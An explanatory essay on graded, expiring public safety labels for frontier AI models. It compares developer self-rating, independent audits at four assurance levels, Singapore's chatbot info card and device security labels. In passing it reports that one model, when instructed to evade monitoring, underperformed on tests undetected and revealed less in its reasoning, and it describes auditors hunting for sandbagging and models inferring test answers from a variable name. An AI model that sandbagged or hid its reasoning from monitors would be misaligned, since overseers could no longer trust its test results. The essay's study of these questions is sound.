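# Graded, expiring safety labels for frontier AI models

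## What a safety label would tell a buyer, and what buyers are told now

A safety label for an AI model is a short public statement of how safe the model is. It shows a grade, who assigned it and on what evidence, and it expires on a set date or when the model changes. The obvious precedent is the energy label on a refrigerator, which grades appliances on a scale so that buyers can compare them without knowing any engineering. Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time, have no close equivalent. Parts of the idea exist, such as Singapore's information card for chatbots, but no scheme in force in October 2026 appears to combine a grade, an expiry date and a tie to one version of a model in a form meant for buyers.

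Suppose a hospital wants a language model to draft discharge letters and answer patients' questions at night, and two developers (companies that train and release models) have each offered it one. The hospital would be the deployer, the organisation that uses the model in its own work. It wants to know how often each model makes up a dose, how each responds to a patient who writes about wanting to die, and whether text hidden in a referral letter can take control of the model, an attack called prompt injection. It also wants the model it tries out in spring to be the same one it is running in autumn. A bank would ask about account balances instead of doses, but would have most of the same concerns.

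The hospital can settle some of this alone. It can run a few hundred old cases through both models and have its doctors grade the letters. It should do this whatever label exists, because no outside rater knows its patients. But a trial of that size will miss most rare faults. A fault that occurs in 1 letter in 2,000 has only about a 14% chance of appearing in a sample of 300.

The hospital also lacks access. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, describe a buyer who has to combine two flawed sources. The developer knows its own system but has a commercial interest in the verdict. Outside testers have no such interest, but most of them work from the public product and public documents, which rarely disclose the exact test conditions or whether the developer softened or withheld a bad result. Brundage and colleagues think publishing everything would not solve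 this, because some details have to stay confidential and much of the rest takes an expert to interpret. An account of how a safeguard works, for example, can help people break it.

They also expect the market to suffer. Careful developers have higher costs than careless ones who make the same claims, and a buyer who cannot tell them apart has no reason to pay more (economists call this adverse selection). They propose assessments that many buyers can share, as cloud computing customers came to share standard assurance reports. Several of them work for organisations that already test AI models and so have a stake in this proposal, but their diagnosis of the problem looks sound regardless.

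### One product name, several systems

The word "model" is too imprecise for a label. Strictly, a model is a set of weights, the numbers fixed by training. A snapshot is one fixed version, with an identifier that always refers to that version. A buyer may never name a snapshot, because developers also offer aliases, which are stable product names that they can later point to a new snapshot.

Besides the snapshot, the deployed system includes a system prompt (standing instructions the model receives before the user's first message), filters that block some requests and answers, tools such as a search engine or a link to patient records, and routing, which determines which model handles each request. Any of these can change while the product name stays the same. Such a change is a silent update if it alters behaviour and nobody discloses it with a version and a date.

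Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, illustrates how safeguards and system prompts affect a model's behavior. The two products have identical weights. Fable 5.1, which is for general use, has additional safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity, and Mythos 5.1 relaxes some of them for vetted customers. Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models, but safety instructions in the system prompt on claude.ai, Anthropic's own chat service, improved its handling of them. A hospital that builds its own service writes its own system prompt, so it cannot count on that improvement.

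A grade for the weights alone would therefore be the same for both products. Grading every customer's finished system is hardly practical either, because there are too many. The workable option is probably to grade a snapshot of the model in a stated configuration and indicate how far a buyer can depart from it before the grade stops applying.

### The fields of a label

A full label needs nine fields. One lists the hazards the rater tested for, so that buyers don't assume the grade covers others. Brundage and colleagues sort the risks of frontier AI into intentional misuse, unintended behaviour (such as a wrong dose), information security, and social effects such as addiction to AI. If a rater tested only for misuse, the label should not imply that the rater also checked the model's doses.

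The assurance level is separate from the grade and expresses how much confidence the assessment deserves, given the rater's access and independence. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4. At AAL-1, which they regard as the peak of current practice, the auditor examines a particular system for a limited time and relies heavily on information from the company. AAL-2 requires the auditor to see more non-public information, rely less on the company's word and examine the company as a whole. At AAL-4 the auditor could rule out material deception, though neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is feasible yet. A grade of B at AAL-2 may well be more useful to a hospital than an A at AAL-1, but a buyer couldn't see that from a label showing only the letter.

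The label expires automatically on a set date, and it can be revoked earlier if the grade no longer holds. Its conditions of validity include triggers, which are events the scheme defines in advance as requiring disclosure, a new rating or withdrawal. Brundage and colleagues want much the same for audit findings, which they think can become misleading within days or weeks. Each finding would state its assumptions and lapse automatically when a key assumption fails.

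In the specimen below the model, the developer and the rater are all invented.

| Field | Specimen entry |
|---|---|
| Object rated | Heron 2, from Alder AI: snapshot heron-2-0914 with filter set 3; reads documents, no other tools |
| Hazards covered | Help with serious misuse; false factual statements; prompt injection. Not covered: clinical accuracy, the developer's own security |
| Grade | C overall, on a scale of A to E (misuse B, false statements C, prompt injection B) |
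| Assurance level | AAL-1 |
| Rater | Quayside Assessment, a private firm; the developer paid |
| Date of issue | 1 October 2026 |
| Expiry | 31 March 2027 |
| Conditions of validity | Same snapshot, same filter set, no new tools. Triggers: a change to any of these, or a serious incident |
| Revocation check | Entry 0147 in the rater's public register |

Each letter grade needs a numerical definition. Suppose A means failure in fewer than 1 in 1,000 test attempts, B in fewer than 1 in 100, C in fewer than 1 in 20, D in fewer than 1 in 5, and E anything worse. The overall grade is the lowest of the hazard grades, so good results on other hazards cannot offset a bad one. OpenAI has used the same rule. As Samadi (2026) notes in *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, it rated GPT-4o "medium" risk overall because the model scored medium on persuasion, although its risk was rated lower in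 every other category. Samadi also warns that readers may remember such a label and forget the method that produced it.

The hospital learns from the specimen label that false statements are the model's weak point, that nobody checked the medical content, and that connecting the model to patient records, as the hospital was planning to do, would void the grade. It does not learn how many wrong letters to expect, because the test attempts are not a sample of the hospital's everyday work and a C cannot be converted into an error rate on the ward.

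### Cards, scores, audits, certificates and licences

Several existing documents do part of a label's job. A benchmark score measures a model's performance at one time, on one set of tasks and under one set of conditions, but it doesn't establish what score is good enough. A model card is the developer's description of its model. Samadi recounts that it began as a short document with the model's details, intended use and evaluation data. The system card developed from the model card, but is much longer and also covers safeguards and the reasons for release. Both cards provide evidence, but buyers have to work out the grade themselves.

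A qualified outsider writes an audit report after examining a company's records, technology and claims. Brundage and colleagues divide this work into verification, which checks whether a particular claim is true, and evaluation, which measures the properties of a system or of the organisation behind it. A label could serve as the front page of an audit report, but not every outside report could carry one. Samadi points out that when the British and American government institutes published their tests of OpenAI's o1, they warned readers not to take the findings as a sign that the system was safe or fit for release.

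A certificate attests that a product meets a standard, but doesn't grade how far the product exceeds it. NTIA, the telecommunications agency within the US Commerce Department, says assurance can mean that someone has substantiated claims about an AI system's attributes, that the system meets baseline criteria for trustworthy AI, or both. Certificates mainly provide the baseline kind of assurance. A licence is a permission without which selling or using the product is unlawful. A label by itself forbids nothing, so the hospital could still buy a model graded E.

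### What a buyer receives today

A hospital that considers Claude Fable 5.1 gets a system card whose table of contents lists sections up to page 210. The Claude 4 card had 124 pages, and Samadi thought even that was closer to a dossier than a card. The hospital can find partial answers to its questions scattered through the document: suicide and self-harm from page 66, prompt injection from page 81, factual hallucinations on page 122, and health benchmarks on page 198. Anthropic ran most of the tests in-house and, unless it notes otherwise, on the final snapshots. The summary is fairly candid. It reports that on factual questions without access to sources, Mythos 5.1 declines to answer less often than its predecessor, and so gives more right answers and more wrong ones. That may be the most useful finding in the document for a hospital, but the card doesn't indicate whether the result is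 good enough for any particular use.

Comparing this with the rival offer is even harder. Samadi read eight release documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta and found that the four companies' risk categories do not correspond to one another. The documents mostly omitted exact system prompts, the calibration of thresholds and figures from monitoring after release. This is one reader's judgement, published on a personal website, but anyone can check the point about categories by comparing two of the documents. Customers also have no dependable way to match a document to the version they are using.

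System cards also go out of date. Some revisions are minor, such as the changelog entry in Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6 that lowers a score on a web-research benchmark from 86.81% to 86.57%. A changed risk rating matters more. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (24 July 2026) described an earlier model, Fable 5, as posing "very low" alignment risk, the risk that a model acts on aims its developer did not intend. By 1 September, with Fable 5.1 out, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from this source "low rather than very low", and attributed the change to its own greater uncertainty after recent disclosures of incidents. A hospital with the July document on file would have had to find the September one to learn of the change.

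Buyers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, usually get less information. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 model cards on Hugging Face, a public model repository. More than 90% covered the model's architecture, evaluation metrics and computing requirements, but the cards often mentioned safety evaluation and rarely covered it in depth. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) likewise reports cards that warn that a model "may generate harmful content" without giving a test protocol or any observed failures. A model's popularity explained less than 1% of the variation in how thorough its documentation was.

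Some evidence never reaches buyers. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes public system cards from the private periodic reports that new rules in California, New York and the EU require of developers. A regulator may therefore have a fuller account of a model than a hospital about to rely on it.

### Earlier attempts at labelling AI

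The idea of labelling AI predates all of these models. RAND Europe's *Exploring ways to regulate and build trust in artificial intelligence* collected voluntary schemes from around the world in 2022. Microsoft commissioned the study, and RAND Europe kept editorial control. The study found 36 schemes, according to *RAND Europe featuring the Digital Trust Label* by the Swiss Digital Initiative, which runs one of them. It sorted them into two groups. Labels, certificates, quality marks and seals involve checking an application against set criteria, generally through an audit, while codes of conduct state principles and mostly involve no checks.

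Many of the schemes had yet to gain wide acceptance. RAND Europe listed several reasons, which also apply to labels for frontier models. Assessment is expensive, especially for small firms; the technology changes quickly; a system's effects depend on where and how people use it; and too many competing labels can lower trust. The study focused on low-risk AI. Context is a much bigger problem for frontier models, because the same model can be used in a hospital, a bank and a weapons laboratory.

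Grades were rare even then. Adra-e's *Report on Selection of AI Trust Label* (2023), from an EU-funded project, lists five labels and eleven certificates but only one "rating framework", a road map for standards. The clearest exception is the AI Trust Label from the German engineering association VDE, which is modeled on the EU energy label and rates a system on six ethical values. Most of the expert work also didn't reach the public. Scharowski, Benk and colleagues observed in *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (2023) that research had concentrated on documentation for regulators and specialists, although people affected by AI decisions also need to know that someone has audited the system.

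There was already disagreement over who should issue a label. RAND Europe thought an independent, reputable organisation could strengthen trust in a scheme, while fourteen EU governments, including the Dutch, Irish and French, had pressed for self-certification, according to Adra-e. For frontier models, the dispute has widened to four views. Some people would let developers rate their own models because developers know them best. Others want independent private organisations to rate them, as Brundage and colleagues propose for audits and the AI Safety Index already does for whole companies. A third group wants public authorities to set the ratings, because a private rater cannot compel a developer to open its files. A fourth objects to any single grade, whoever issues it, arguing that safety varies too much between uses for one grade to describe.

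## The case for developers rating their own models

The most obvious candidate to issue a label is the developer, which has to test its model anyway before deciding whether to release it. Its main advantage is access. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra, the flagship it released on 3 September 2026, partly by testing a "helpful-only" version that lacks the usual training to refuse dangerous requests, because a model that refuses to answer can look less capable than it is. Ordinary customers never get that version. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also describes a protein test that the company is retiring, partly because staff found a problem in transcripts of models at work that the scores alone would not have revealed. Nobody had told the model how many of five candidate proteins would bind to a target, but some intermediate versions noticed a variable name containing "single_true" and inferred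 that only one would.

A developer can also rate a model before anyone outside has it. On 7 August 2026, almost four weeks before Astra's release, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the top cybersecurity level for the model. It had reached this conclusion the night before. OpenAI then tightened its internal controls on Astra and paused work that did not meet them. By November, it required a safety review before a model moved from research to employee use and another before public release, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

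The pace of releases is another reason for developers to rate their own models. Anthropic publishes a system card with every model and expects to publish a broader risk report every three to six months. Between 28 May and 1 September 2026 it issued cards for Claude Opus 4.8, for Opus 5, and for the pair Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. An outside firm would have had to finish each assessment within weeks to keep up. Developers can also correct their own mistakes quickly. OpenAI revised Astra's card on three days in September, once because it had misconfigured HealthBench, a health benchmark, and published wrong scores.

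Self-rating takes little work beyond writing up the label, because the tests already exist. A developer can also rate a less capable model by comparing it with one it has already rated. In May Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.8 did not advance the frontier beyond the company's most capable model, and in July it found Opus 5 no more capable overall than Fable 5. Comparison saves a lot of work, but any mistake in rating the first model carries over to the next.

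Some evidence is also unsafe to share. OpenAI tested Astra on 22 challenges built around software like that in its internal systems. Astra solved 10 of them, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 1. All but one of the flaws were zero-days, meaning the software's maintainers didn't previously know about them, and OpenAI is withholding the names of the programs while it reports the flaws. It can base a rating on this evidence without releasing it. Developers can still involve some outsiders, though. OpenAI gave SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, unreleased versions of Astra, including the helpful-only one.

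OpenAI has also shown that a developer can give itself an unwelcome rating. Irregular, an outside security firm, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges, against 34 for Sol, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Those results alone could have supported a lower rating, but OpenAI also had longer experiments of its own and chose the higher one. This is weaker evidence of honesty than it looks, because a top rating for hacking ability also advertises a powerful model. A developer has a clearer reason to rate itself too favorably on measures that can only hurt sales, such as how often its model invents facts.

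### How OpenAI decides on a level

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks capabilities that could contribute to "severe harm", defined as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model reaches High when it significantly increases the risk of such harm by an existing route, and Critical when it opens an unprecedented one. Safeguards are required before release for a High model and during development for a Critical one, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

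| Category | High | Critical | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Helps people with basic technical training create known threats | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can carry out the whole production of a regulated or new biological one without human intervention | High |
| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or finds and exploits useful flaws automatically | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help, or plans and executes new kinds of attack from a general goal | Critical |
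| AI self-improvement | Worth as much as a strong mid-career engineer assisting every OpenAI researcher, compared with 2024 | Fully automates AI research | Below High |

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders, recommends what safeguards a model needs. The company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision.

The levels are based on tests with "indicative thresholds", followed by judgement. For High in biology, OpenAI ran four tests of practical laboratory knowledge and set three of the thresholds at about the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. Astra scored 55.78% on virology troubleshooting, where the threshold was 31%, and 48.44% on a second troubleshooting test, where it was 36.4%. It scored 41.36% on repairing published protocols, below the threshold of 54%. On the fourth test, which covers knowledge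 that people mostly pick up by working in a laboratory, it scored 63.33% against a threshold of 80%, but it had refused many of the questions. OpenAI counted each refusal as a correct answer, which raised the score to 90%. Astra had then exceeded three of the four thresholds, and OpenAI treated it as High as a precaution. The counting rule is sensible, since a refusal can hide knowledge, but without it Astra would have exceeded only two thresholds, and a different company might have counted differently.

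OpenAI was replacing two old tests with three new ones for judging whether a model had reached the Critical level in biology. It acknowledged that thresholds for the new tests were hard to set, and relied on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. Astra scored below every threshold.

In cybersecurity, Astra scored 100% on a public benchmark of known browser-engine flaws, but OpenAI distrusted the score because the model might have seen the flaws in training. In one case, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, recalled a different one and used that instead. OpenAI therefore built a new set from flaws disclosed after the model's knowledge cutoff. Its experts also had Astra attack a hardened browser, supervising it without offering ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on a build that lacked some of the usual protections, and it needed another 12 hours to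 adapt the attack to the official release. Based on these results, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) declared the model Critical on 1 September.

### Anthropic's two thresholds

Anthropic rates chemical and biological danger against two thresholds, CB-1 and CB-2. *Anthropic's CB-2 gap shows biorisk*, a secondary account from gentic.news, reports that CB-1 concerns known weapons and CB-2 new ones. It also reports that Claude Mythos 5 met CB-1 but not CB-2, and that Anthropic applied the protective measures for both anyway. A model's safeguards can therefore differ from those its level calls for, and here they were stricter.

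The definition of CB-2 has already changed. It used to describe help for moderately resourced teams with expert backing. Under version 3.3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets these thresholds, the test is whether a model could stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, according to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks company documents. The new wording is easier to apply to a test result, but the threshold also seems harder to meet, so ratings from before and after the change may not be directly comparable.

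### A higher level does not mean a safer product

All of these levels measure dangerous capability and determine which safeguards a model needs. They don't measure how safe the product is once those safeguards are in place. Astra, the clearest example, has the worst cybersecurity rating OpenAI has given, yet OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes it as harder to jailbreak (trick into giving forbidden help) than Sol and better at staying within its authorised tasks. In OpenAI's own tests, it resisted 99.79% of instructions hidden in outside documents, up from 96.23%, so about one-eighteenth as many attacks got through.

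If those figures hold up, a hospital worried about a booby-trapped referral letter would do better with Astra than with Sol. But it would choose Sol if it read Astra's "Critical" level as a bad grade. A low level can mislead just as easily, since a model that is bad at hacking may still invent drug doses. Astra did get worse in one respect, though. When OpenAI instructed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on tests without being caught, and OpenAI found that its written reasoning revealed less than Sol's.

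To turn such ratings of what a model can do into a safety label, developers would have to rate the risk that remains after safeguards. Anthropic's ratings of alignment risk as "low" or "very low" come closest to this, but they cover only one kind of risk and use words rather than numbers.

### Singapore's info card

The chatbot info card from Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, is the best working example of information written for users. Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI (2026), told parliament in May that it was exploring "nutrition labels" for AI applications. The minister, Josephine Teo, told Reuters that the government might start with a voluntary scheme and see how well the labels worked before taking another step, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Singapore in talks with tech firms about adding ‘nutrition labels’ to AI*. IMDA's guidelines followed on 20 July 2026,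 according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore new transparency guidelines for generative AI chatbots* (2026).

The card has four fields:

- what the chatbot can and cannot do, including prohibited uses
- how reliable and safe it is, with the main risks, the safeguards and what users should watch for
- what happens to users' data
- how users can report a problem

IMDA encourages at least one concrete statement in each. A warning that the chatbot makes factual errors and that users should check important answers would count, but "We take safety seriously" would not. There is no grade, and a deployer may describe how well its safeguards work without giving any scores. IMDA thinks universal safety thresholds may be impractical because risks vary so much between uses.

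The deployer fills in the card, on the reasoning that it knows its application and users best and that users will turn to it first when something goes wrong. For the same reasons, the card covers applications rather than models. Most consumers encounter a model only inside an application, and governments and companies had already put a lot of work into disclosure about models. If the hospital opened its night-time question service to patients in Singapore, it would write the card itself. Its discharge-letter tool would fall outside the guidelines because only staff use it.

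Deployers should publish the card by the time the chatbot is available, including for pilots, and update it within a reasonable time when a change meaningfully affects users. IMDA's examples of such changes are a switch to a model that behaves differently on sensitive topics, a big change in the filters, and a new ability such as web browsing. If there are no such changes, IMDA suggests a periodic review, for instance once a year. The card can include the date of its last update and the chatbot's version, but it never expires. Moving to a newer version of the same model may not require updating the card if nothing significant has changed, and the deployer decides what is significant.

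A real weakness of the info card is that the deployer may be unable to tell when the developer has updated the model. IMDA does not expect deployers to vouch for things they cannot verify, such as the model provider's internal safety tests. A hospital could fill in its card honestly and still miss an unannounced update. The card therefore needs something like a model label to support it.

It is too early to judge the results. Organisations including Google, Meta, two banks and Singapore Airlines told IMDA they intended to refer to the guidelines within six to twelve months, according to Marketing-Interactive's *IMDA rolls out transparency guidelines for GenAI chatbots*. MDDI still describes the guidelines as a voluntary baseline, and says it will consider how well existing measures work when it addresses specific risks.

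### Every company has its own scale

Even if every developer rated its models honestly, a buyer could not compare them, because companies use different scales and risk categories. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, quotes the safety policies of twelve developers side by side. Nine set capability thresholds. OpenAI and Microsoft both use the labels High and Critical, but with different meanings. Microsoft would rate a model Critical if it made it much easier for an unskilled person to develop a known biological weapon, whereas OpenAI rates help for novices with known threats as High.

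The scales also change over time. OpenAI dropped its Low and Medium levels in the second version of its framework. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, concedes that these levels did little to constrain releases, but argues that they helped people think about how models differ. A buyer needs that kind of comparison. In August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting the framework again because its models were approaching or reaching the top thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

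Developers have to revise a scale once a model reaches the top of it. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, for example, calls for signatories to set measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached. But the Astra case shows how much discretion this leaves developers. The 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt development at Critical until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, continued smaller work under stricter controls, and on 1 September announced both that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were sufficient for release. OpenAI may well have been right, but the same company defined the level, applied it, and decided what would satisfy it.

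Outsiders can have trouble even finding out who does the rating. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI replied that the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

### What device labels add

Defenders of self-rating can answer that outsiders could police a developer's declaration without rating the model themselves. Two labels for connected devices, such as routers and smart cameras, work this way.

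Germany's IT security label, created under a 2021 law, has no grades. The manufacturer declares that its product meets the published requirements for its category, and the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) checks that the declaration is plausible without first testing the product. The label normally runs for two years and has a QR code that leads to the product's BSI page, where the agency can post newly discovered flaws. While the label is valid, the BSI can test the product at random or because something looks wrong. If the product falls short, the manufacturer usually gets a chance to fix it. The BSI can then publicise the problem or withdraw the label.

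Singapore's Cyber Security Agency launched its graded Cybersecurity Labelling Scheme in 2020. Each level includes the requirements of the one below.

| Level | What the product must meet | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic requirements, such as no shared default passwords and a supply of security updates | Manufacturer's declaration |
| 2 | Secure design and maintenance over the product's life | Manufacturer's declaration |
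| 3 | No common known flaws in the software | Laboratory analysis of the software |
| 4 | Resistance to common attacks | Laboratory attempts to break in |

A label lasts as long as the manufacturer provides security updates for the device, up to three years, and the agency can revoke it. In 2022 the two countries agreed to recognise each other's labels for many consumer devices, with the German label counting as Level 2. They could do this because both schemes had published their requirements and drew on the same European standard for device security.

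The Singaporean levels combine how secure a product is with how thoroughly its security has been checked, so a Level 1 camera could be just as secure as a Level 4 one whose manufacturer paid for the tests. But the scheme sensibly accepts the manufacturer's word for simple claims and requires laboratory tests for stronger ones.

For frontier models, common definitions would be the hardest part to copy. OpenAI has called for shared capability thresholds so that careful companies are not at a disadvantage, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. OpenAI suggests basing them partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. That would give the industry a common measure of capability, but it would fall far short of a safety grade. The Greek outlet InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη*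 (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that outsiders cannot verify the perplexity values OpenAI has published, and that OpenAI's chief scientist admits such values are hard to compare between companies.

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, as quoted by METR, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. A developer that breaks the commitments in its framework can therefore face legal penalties, though each developer still writes its own thresholds.

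Spot checks would work well for some claims and badly for others. An inspector can find out in minutes whether a router has a shared default password. A claim that a fixed snapshot of a model resists 99% of the attacks in a standard set of documents would take longer to check, but anyone with access to that snapshot and a similar set could do it. A claim that a model falls short of helping an expert build a new weapon would be harder to check, because the inspector would need versions of the model that only the developer has, and probably many experts. A self-declared grade for prompt injection is therefore fairly believable for the hospital, provided that somebody does check and that a false declaration costs the developer more than the label does.

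## The case for independent private raters

Spot checks can confirm some of a developer's claims, but a claim about weapons or hacking may depend on versions of the model that only the developer has. Supporters of independent private raters want to give an outside firm access to those versions, and to internal records and staff. The firm would publish its verdict and keep the evidence confidential. Accountants already audit companies this way, examining confidential books and signing an opinion that investors can read.

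Brundage and colleagues make a detailed case for extending this arrangement to AI. They object to self-rating partly because developers have a motive to shade the truth, but they also think honest developers miss things. A close-knit team can talk itself out of seriously considering that the model might fail. Commercial deadlines also put pressure on safety staff to narrow their checks or sign off early. An outside rater has no launch date to meet and can keep its test questions private, whereas a developer that writes its own tests can train on them, even by accident.

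There is some evidence that outside testing works. British and American government institutes tested models before release and found safety problems, which the developers then fixed. The testers were public bodies, though, so this is better evidence for outside testing in general than for private testing.

Independent raters would probably help buyers most by making models easier to compare. The two developers trying to sell to the hospital each use their own risk categories and scales, whereas one rater could run the same tests on both models and grade them on one scale. A rater that works with several companies may also recognise a fault it has seen elsewhere.

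An independent grade could help the hospital in court, too. The law is unsettled on what counts as reasonable care in deploying a frontier model, and a hospital sued over a harmful letter could show that it had relied on a recognised outside assessment. Insurers could use the same grade to set their terms. Some insurers exclude AI-related harm, according to Brundage and colleagues, because the risks are new, possibly catastrophic and poorly understood. They cite a proposed underwriting standard from the AI Underwriting Company, where two of the paper's authors work, as a sign that cover could depend on whether a model has passed an audit.

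### How a rater can use evidence it cannot publish

Developers have good reasons to keep some evidence confidential, such as the names of programs with unfixed flaws. Brundage and colleagues think auditors can handle such material with methods that other industries already use. Auditors can work on the company's premises or on monitored, company-issued laptops. In a merger, "clean teams" read a rival's confidential files but stay out of decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict. An AI auditor could split its staff in a similar way.

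OpenMined, which develops privacy software, has tried a newer system with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute. It lets an evaluator test a company's model without either side revealing the model or the tests to the other. So far they have used it only on small systems that were not in production.

The company's board, and sometimes a regulator, would receive the full audit report. The public would get a summary, with the auditor's statement that it is fair. A label could carry the summary's main points. The hospital would still have to trust the auditor's reading of evidence it cannot see, but it would no longer have to rely on the seller's reading alone.

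### Why private firms and not an agency

A government agency could in principle do all of this, but Brundage and colleagues doubt that most governments could hire and keep enough specialists, or adapt their methods as quickly as the models change. They also worry about concentrating power. Governments already regulate AI, enforce the rules and set national security policy on it, so leaving the audits to private organisations would spread control more widely.

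They would still have government set minimum requirements for auditors and punish negligent ones. A non-profit body, modelled on the one that oversees the auditors of American public companies, would inspect the auditors' work and could revoke their accreditation. It could pay more than a government agency, which would help it compete with AI companies for staff.

Private rating could plausibly grow faster, but this was still a forecast when Brundage and colleagues made it. They found that, as of December 2025, outside evaluations usually happened only once, under confidential contracts, and that developers sometimes did not name the evaluator. Private firms can pay more than a ministry, but they recruit from the same small group of specialists. Brundage and colleagues suggest training academics and letting large professional firms subcontract the technical work, which should help if the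 quality of auditors holds up as their number grows.

Lawsuits are another obstacle. Auditors have far less money than the companies they would assess, and a developer might sue over an honest finding that hurt its sales or share price. Auditors could reasonably respond by turning down the riskiest models, where an outside opinion is most valuable. The paper therefore proposes limited legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow accepted practice. Labels would make this protection more necessary, because a D grade is easier to put in a headline and to blame for lost sales than a paragraph of reservations in an audit report.

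### The four assurance levels

An outside rating can rest on three weeks of testing or on several years inside the company. The AI Assurance Levels of Brundage and colleagues are meant to show that difference. Brundage and colleagues describe their cost estimates as very uncertain, and the dates in the last column are forecasts from January 2026.

| Level | Time needed | Estimated cost | When it might be feasible |
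|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited assurance | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already feasible |
| AAL-2, moderate assurance | Months, at least | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026, with investment in methods and confidentiality |
| AAL-3, high assurance | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027, with heavy investment |
| AAL-4, very high assurance | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027, with heavy investment |

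At AAL-1, the auditor sends questions to several versions of the model, can read the model's reasoning before each answer, and can switch off the filters that normally block dangerous requests and answers. The company provides an outline of its safeguards, an organisation chart and written statements about how it trained the model, which the auditor takes largely at face value. This audit can reveal a model that readily writes working attack code, or a safeguard that plainly fails. A typical conclusion would be that three weeks of testing found no evidence that the system reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack. The auditor would probably miss abilities that take skill to draw out, policies that staff ignore and systems the company never mentioned. Brundage and colleagues concede that some professions would not call this an audit. They count METR's review of Anthropic's report on sabotage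 risk among the first examples.

AAL-2 gives the auditor a partial view of the model's internals, samples of training and testing logs, and the company's unredacted safety case (its structured argument that the system is safe). The auditor interviews staff in several departments, repeats some of the company's own tests, and looks for sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test. The auditor could confirm that the results are reproducible and that the company followed its own release procedure. This is enough to catch sloppiness and cherry-picked results, but not to reliably catch fraud, because the auditor still assumes that the samples are representative and that nobody is actively deceiving it.

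At AAL-2, the auditor compares statistical signatures to confirm that the model it tested is the one customers are using. This check matters a great deal for labels, and AAL-1 doesn't include it. The specimen label for Heron 2, issued at AAL-1, names an exact snapshot, but the rater would have only the developer's word that customers receive it.

At AAL-3, the audit covers everything the company does unless the parties agree otherwise. Auditors can examine any system or decision, have full access to all the models, and monitor training and deployment for years. Someone other than the company has to fund the audit. The auditors could conclude, for example, that the company has carried out no secret training run above an agreed size. They still have to assume that their monitoring equipment works and that at least one of them is honest and competent. Brundage and colleagues think a very suspicious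 party would not rely on AAL-3 when the stakes were extremely high.

AAL-4 is for such a party. It adds tamper-evident records, surprise inspections and rewards for whistleblowers. Several audit teams work separately, and they destroy samples of computer chips to look for tampering. This leaves very little to trust, mainly the assumption that nobody has invented a completely new method of evasion or found an unknown weakness in well-studied cryptography. Its intended uses include verifying a safety agreement between the United States and China. A hospital doesn't need this level of assurance and would be unwise to wait for it.

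The choice for labels in the near future is therefore between AAL-1 and AAL-2. Time will probably be a bigger problem than cost, since a million dollars is small next to the cost of building a frontier model. At the pace of Anthropic's releases in the summer of 2026, an AAL-2 audit begun on the day of one release could easily have still been under way at the next. Some of the work would carry over, because a company's procedures change more slowly than its models, but the tests of the model would have to start again. New models may have to launch with an AAL-1 grade and receive an AAL-2 grade later, if they are still on sale.

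### Why a grade needs an assurance level

The assurance level can greatly change how reliable a letter is, even when the letter's definition stays the same. Suppose 100 models apply for a rating. Half deserve a B, and half deserve a C because of faults that are hard to find. A short audit misses the faults in half of the C models and gives those 25 a B by mistake. Buyers then see 75 models with a B, of which only 50, or about 67%, deserve it. If a deeper audit misses the faults in only a tenth of the C models, 55 models get a B, and about 91% of them deserve it.

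In this example every C is correct, whichever audit produced it. Real raters also sometimes grade a model too low, for instance by setting up a test wrongly, but the developer has every reason to point out those mistakes and none to point out faults the auditor missed. The reliability of a good grade therefore depends much more on the assurance level than the reliability of a bad one does, and a scheme could reasonably refuse to award an A below AAL-2.

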